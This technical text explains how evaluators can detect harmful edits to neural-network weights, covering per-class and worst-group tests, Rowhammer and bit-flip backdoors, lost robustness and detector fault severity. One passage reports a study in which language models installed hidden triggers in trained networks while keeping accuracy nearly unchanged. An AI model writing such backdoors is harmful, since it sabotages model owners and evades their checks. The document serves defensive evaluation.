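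A hash of the weight file can't be used to tell whether a change matters. Flipping the last bit of one weight triggers the same alarm as a legitimate update or an edit that ruins the classifier. Hashing the file also misses any fault in memory after loading, such as a Rowhammer flip. To catch those faults, the owner has to check the weights in memory repeatedly.

*NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji et al., 2025) checks for altered weights while the system is running. It keeps two differently trained networks in memory and stores the sum of each pair of corresponding weights. If a sum no longer matches, simpler checksums for each layer identify the damaged network, which the system then repairs using the other one. The tests used random bit flips. An attacker could get past the first check by making equal and opposite changes to a pair of weights, which are very unlikely to occur by accident.

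Other checks target deliberate edits. *SANAI* stores check bits, calculated with a secret key, inside the weights. In a small language model, it detected and repaired between 1 and 100 adversarially chosen bit flips in all 20 trials, with no false alarms. It also detected a stealthy attack that used 160 flips to reduce a larger model's accuracy on exam questions from 70% to 37%.

Direct checks of the weights and a fixed test of the outputs complement each other. If the hash has changed, the fixed test gives a first indication of how far the predictions have moved, and a full before-and-after test can measure the harm. The fixed test can also reveal problems when the weights are intact, such as a change to a temperature setting stored in a separate file, which alters the confidences without changing the hash of the weights.

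## Harms that these measures do not show

A full before-and-after test measures harm only on the inputs in the test set, and its averages count every input equally. So an edit can ruin accuracy on a rare class, make the model respond to a hidden trigger or make it easier to fool, yet leave mean confidence, entropy and ECE almost unchanged. Large changes in these measures can also be harmless.

### One class in a hundred

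Suppose an edit lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.40 on one class that makes up 1% of the test set, and changes nothing else. Mean confidence falls by only 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005. If the clean model was perfectly calibrated and the predicted labels stay the same, ECE rises from 0 to 0.005. Even if the edited model gets every image of that class wrong, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point.

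Log-loss shows the new errors more clearly if they are confident. Lowering the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.40 adds 0.81 nats per affected image, or 0.008 nats averaged over the test set. Lowering it to one in a million adds 13.7 nats per affected image, or 0.14 on average, which is hard to overlook.

Results for each class reveal the damage even in a small test set. Suppose the set has 1,000 images, ten of them from the damaged class, and the change in confidence otherwise varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.20. The overall mean then has a standard error of 0.006, so a fall of 0.005 can't be distinguished from noise. The mean for the damaged class has a standard error of 0.063, so its fall of 0.50 is about eight standard errors. With 100 classes, an alarm limit of 3.5 standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm at roughly 5%, and the damaged class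 would still far exceed that limit.

The evaluator should group the images by their correct class, or by the clean model's label if the correct classes are unknown. Grouping by the edited model's label can hide the damage. If the edited model labels nearly all aeroplanes as birds, the few images it still labels as aeroplanes may look normal.

Class averages can also hide harm to a smaller group within a class. If an edit lowers confidence by 0.50 only on lorries at night, and these make up 5% of the lorry images, the mean for lorries falls by 0.025. Worst-group reporting can reveal this harm. The evaluator divides the test set in advance by relevant conditions, such as lighting, camera or hospital, and reports the group with the largest loss. This method can only find harm to groups that someone thought to define. As with the worst of several edits, the evaluator should measure the worst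 group again on new data.

### Attacks on a single class or a single input

An attacker can aim for this kind of concentrated damage. *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Wang and Gao, 2023) studies small weight edits that are hard to notice in normal use. In the 2022 preprint, they attacked one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in two image classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet56. Each weight could change by up to a fixed percentage of its size. At a limit of 10%, accuracy in both networks was 1% on the chosen class and 80% on the other nine. At a limit of 2%, accuracy on the chosen class was 11% in VGG19 and 52% in ResNet56.

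The 10% limit implies that VGG19's overall accuracy fell from 80% before the attack to about 72%. An evaluator would notice that drop, but the same damage to one of a thousand equally common classes would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

An attack on a single input is even harder to detect. Yu and colleagues took 100 test images that each network classified correctly even under a standard attack on the input. They edited the weights separately for each image, changing no weight by more than 2%. Both networks still classified all 100 unaltered images correctly, but the standard attack now fooled them on every one. They tested each edit only on its own image, so the experiment does not show how it affected the others.

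Other attacks directly make the network misclassify a chosen input. *One-Bit Flip Is All You Need* describes an attacker who takes part in training and releases a model that is especially easy to attack with a later bit flip. The method targets 8-bit networks. When other researchers adapted it to 32-bit weights, it needed thousands of flips but lowered overall accuracy by only 0.13 to 2.61 points on four data sets.

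Results for each class don't reveal an edit that targets a single image, because one image barely changes a class average or an overall one. The model's owner can instead keep a list of inputs that an attacker might target, such as the faces of people allowed through a door. The evaluator then compares the clean and edited models' outputs on each input, both unaltered and after a standard input attack. If the attacker chose an input that isn't on the list, only a direct check of the weights will reveal the edit.

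### Hidden triggers

A backdoored model can pass any test that doesn't include its trigger. Li, Meng and colleagues (*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, 2025) installed backdoors in image classifiers with 32-bit weights by flipping one bit. On average, the trigger succeeded on 99.6% of images, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06 points.

The next table gives Li, Meng and colleagues' main results. GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign photographs. The last three columns show the share of test images that the model assigned to the attacker's target class.

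| Data set | Clean accuracy | Accuracy lost | Clean model, with trigger | Edited model, no trigger | Edited model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.45% | 0.01 points | 14.26% | 10.24% | 99.96% |
| GTSRB | 90.85% | 0.16 points | 4.57% | 3.27% | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.96% | 0.05 points | 1.36% | 1.27% | 99.93% |
| ImageNet | 81.07% | 0.003 points | 0.65% | 0.11% | 99.33% |

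On CIFAR-10, the edit lowers accuracy by about one image in the 10,000-image test set. Counting how often the edited model predicts each class would not reveal the harm either, because without the trigger it chose the attacker's class for 10.24% of the images, close to the 10% that belong to that class. The harm appears only when the evaluator tests the edited weights with the trigger. For quantized networks, *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) reports an average trigger success rate of 98.9% and an average accuracy loss of 0.0% after a single bit flip.

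In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked five general-purpose language models to install backdoors in trained networks by editing their weights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most successful. The table shows its results for a small digit classifier, an image classifier and a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned to sort news articles into four categories. A false positive is an input from another class that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class even though the trigger is absent.

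| Edited network | Accuracy | Trigger success | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, MNIST | 94.99% → 94.99% | 0.58% → 100% | 0.61% → 0.61% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.96% → 90.53% | 1.29% → 100% | 1.11% → 1.76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, news articles | 94.79% → 94.50% | 0.94% → 100% | 0.70% → 0.95% |

In the digit classifier, accuracy and false positives were unchanged to two decimal places. For the news articles, false positives rose by about ten out of 3,990 articles. The loss of 1.43 points in ResNet-18 is large enough to notice, but an evaluator who saw only that figure would probably report a slightly worse classifier rather than a backdoor.

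Less careful edits are easier to notice. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's edit to ResNet-18 also achieved 100% trigger success, but it lowered accuracy to 69.47% and raised false positives to 24.41%. Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three networks. Wang, Lu and Li evaluated the edited networks that the language models returned, so their results don't show how often a new request would succeed.

Neither study measured confidence. A backdoor might still shift the probabilities slightly on ordinary inputs, and a paired comparison of logits could detect this, but a detectable shift is not guaranteed.

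An evaluator who suspects a particular trigger can add a simple test by running both models on the same inputs with and without the trigger, and comparing confidences as well as labels. Confidences matter because a backdoor like the one Zeng and colleagues built can make a model uncertain without changing its answers. The clean model is needed as a baseline because the trigger alone moved some CIFAR-10 images into the attacker's class.

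An unknown trigger is much harder to test for. For each class, methods such as Neural Cleanse search for a small pattern that makes the classifier assign images to that class, and they flag any class for which an unusually small pattern is enough. Li, Meng and colleagues object that owners usually run such checks before deployment, while their attack flips a bit in memory afterwards. They add that repeated checks leave gaps in which an attacker can act. A later comparison of the weights in memory would detect the flip if it were still there, but would not prevent harm done before then.

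### Lost robustness

A weight edit can also make a classifier easier to fool with altered inputs. *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* showed this for chosen bit flips, and Yu and colleagues prove that such edits exist under certain conditions.

Their theorem on whole data sets, as stated in the 2022 preprint, concerns a trained network with one hidden layer. It fixes two limits, one on how far each weight may move and one on how far an attacker may alter an input. If the hidden layer is wide enough, and the weights and inputs meet some technical conditions, at least one edit within the first limit has both of these effects:

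- Accuracy on normal inputs is at least as high as before.
- For at least half of the normal inputs, some alteration within the second limit produces a wrong label.

When the limits are small, halving either of them doubles the width that the theorem requires.

The edit constructed in the proof does not change the logits for any normal input. Mean confidence, entropy, log-loss and ECE would therefore stay the same, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence would be zero, however many normal inputs the evaluator tested. This is possible because normal inputs don't vary in every direction. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are always black, so an edit can change how the network responds to bright corners without changing its response to any real digit.

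Yu and colleagues consider the condition on the inputs clearly satisfied for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it is less certain for CIFAR-10 because the proof needs directions at right angles to all normal inputs. Photographs may vary in few ways and still leave no such direction, just as a curved line can wind through all three dimensions of a room.

The experiments do not depend on this condition. Yu and colleagues used versions of VGG19 and ResNet56 trained to resist adversarial examples. They measured adversarial accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly when a standard attack may change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. They compared random edits with edits chosen to lower adversarial accuracy while keeping ordinary accuracy high:

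| Network | Largest change per weight | Accuracy, random edit | Adversarial accuracy, random edit | Accuracy, chosen edit | Adversarial accuracy, chosen edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | None | 80% | 45% | 80% | 45% |
| VGG19 | 4% | 80% | 37% | 77% | 30% |
| VGG19 | 10% | 78% | 34% | 77% | 8% |
| ResNet56 | None | 83% | 49% | 83% | 49% |
| ResNet56 | 4% | 82.7% | 48.0% | 85% | 27% |
| ResNet56 | 10% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 87% | 1% |

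At the 10% limit, the chosen edit destroyed nearly all of ResNet56's robustness but raised its ordinary accuracy by four points. Ordinary accuracy probably rose because training for robustness usually lowers it, and the edit reversed that effect. An evaluator who measured only ordinary accuracy would conclude that the edit had improved the network. In VGG19, the chosen edit lowered adversarial accuracy by 37 points, but a random edit of the same size also lowered it by 11.

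The robust ResNet-50 that Emde and colleagues tested was underconfident, so an edit that undid its robust training might raise its confidence and also improve its calibration, lowering its ECE. Yu and colleagues did not measure confidence or ECE.

In the experiments, depth mattered more than width. Adversarial accuracy fell from 44% to 19% at the 4% limit in a VGG19 network with 32 extra layers. It fell from 44% to 30% in a version 2.5 times as wide as the original, about the same drop as in the original. A separate theorem predicts the effect of depth by showing that, under further conditions, edits to a sufficiently deep network can push a robustness score below any chosen value without lowering accuracy.

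To detect lost robustness, the evaluator has to attack the inputs of the original and edited models in the same way and compare their adversarial accuracies. Another estimate takes less computation. It divides the logit margin by how quickly the margin changes as the pixels change, but it can miss the loss of robustness. In one test, Yu and colleagues swapped pairs of weights in ResNet56. Adversarial accuracy fell from 49% to 26%, while the estimate fell only from 0.0194 to 0.0193.

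The attack on the inputs must also be strong, since a weak one makes both models look robust. Normally trained classifiers often have almost no adversarial accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, so comparing two of them requires smaller perturbations to show a difference.

### Errors with different costs

Accuracy, log-loss and ECE don't depend on how much harm an error causes. In *Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022), average precision, the standard score for object detectors, overstated danger in some cases and hid it in others. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence. Average precision ranks the boxes from all images together by confidence within each class. It is high if the detector finds most of the real objects and ranks correct boxes above false ones.

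Qutub and colleagues flipped random single bits in three object detectors. For YOLOv3 on the KITTI driving data set, weight faults lowered average precision from 89.4% to 34.4%, but in one example with the same detector and data set, detections changed in only 3.2% of the images. In images affected by weight faults, the detector produced an average of 59 extra false objects, and mean confidence rose from 0.52 to 1.00. Average precision ranks the detections from all images together by confidence, so these false objects ranked at the top, and a few affected images lowered the score for the whole test set.

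For another detector, Faster R-CNN, average precision changed by no more than about 0.8%, although weight faults altered the detections in 1.5% to 1.8% of images. In the affected KITTI images, the detector lost an average of 29.6% of its correct detections. Mean confidence only rose from 0.88 to 0.89. A missed object has no confidence score, so the mean covers only the remaining boxes, and an evaluator who tracked confidence alone would not notice the missing cars and pedestrians.

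Qutub and colleagues propose counting the images in which the number of false or missed objects changes. They report severity separately, for example as the share of the image that false objects cover. The count also includes faults that correct an error, so a high count doesn't prove harm without the severity figures.

Random permanent faults resemble weight edits more closely than temporary ones do, because they affect every later image. In a simulation on a driving video of 126 frames, 3% of the permanent weight faults caused YOLOv3 to report false objects that persisted from frame to frame. On average, these objects covered more than 83% of the image. A program that tracks objects over time can filter out a false object that appears for a single frame, but it may accept one that persists.

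An evaluator can measure how serious a classifier's errors are by giving each kind of error a severity score before the test and comparing the average score per input. Suppose two edits each cause 20 new errors in 1,000 images, with the same confidences, so that accuracy, mean confidence and ECE are the same for both. The first edit makes the model confuse cars with vans 20 times. Each confusion scores 1, which adds 0.020 to the average. The second edit causes 18 of these confusions and two missed pedestrians, which score 100 each, and adds 0.218.

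Two images account for more than 90% of the second edit's estimated harm, so the estimate is very uncertain. The evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by testing many more images of pedestrians and weighting the results by how often pedestrians appear in practice.

### Large shifts that do little harm

Suppose a photo archive files each picture under its predicted class and discards the probabilities. An edit that halves all the logits could lower mean confidence from 0.90 to 0.70 and raise ECE by 20 points, but every picture would still go in the same folder. Edit A, which changed no predicted class, would be equally harmless there.

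Even an edit that changes labels can be harmless. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog. If an application only needs to know whether a photograph shows a dog, an edit that makes the classifier confuse Samoyeds with other white breeds does no damage, although it lowers accuracy and may change many labels.

The evaluator can find out whether a shift matters by running the complete system with each model and counting the inputs on which the final decision differs. The count is zero for the archive. Where the count isn't zero, the evaluator can use the severity assigned to each error to judge how much the changed decisions matter.

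Testing the complete system is safer than assuming that it ignores changes in confidence. Qutub and colleagues cite an earlier study of YOLOv3 that treats changes in object confidence as tolerable, but detectors commonly discard boxes below a confidence threshold before passing the rest on. If the threshold is 0.5 and an edit lowers the confidence of a pedestrian's box from 0.55 to 0.45, a braking system that uses only the remaining boxes will not receive that box.
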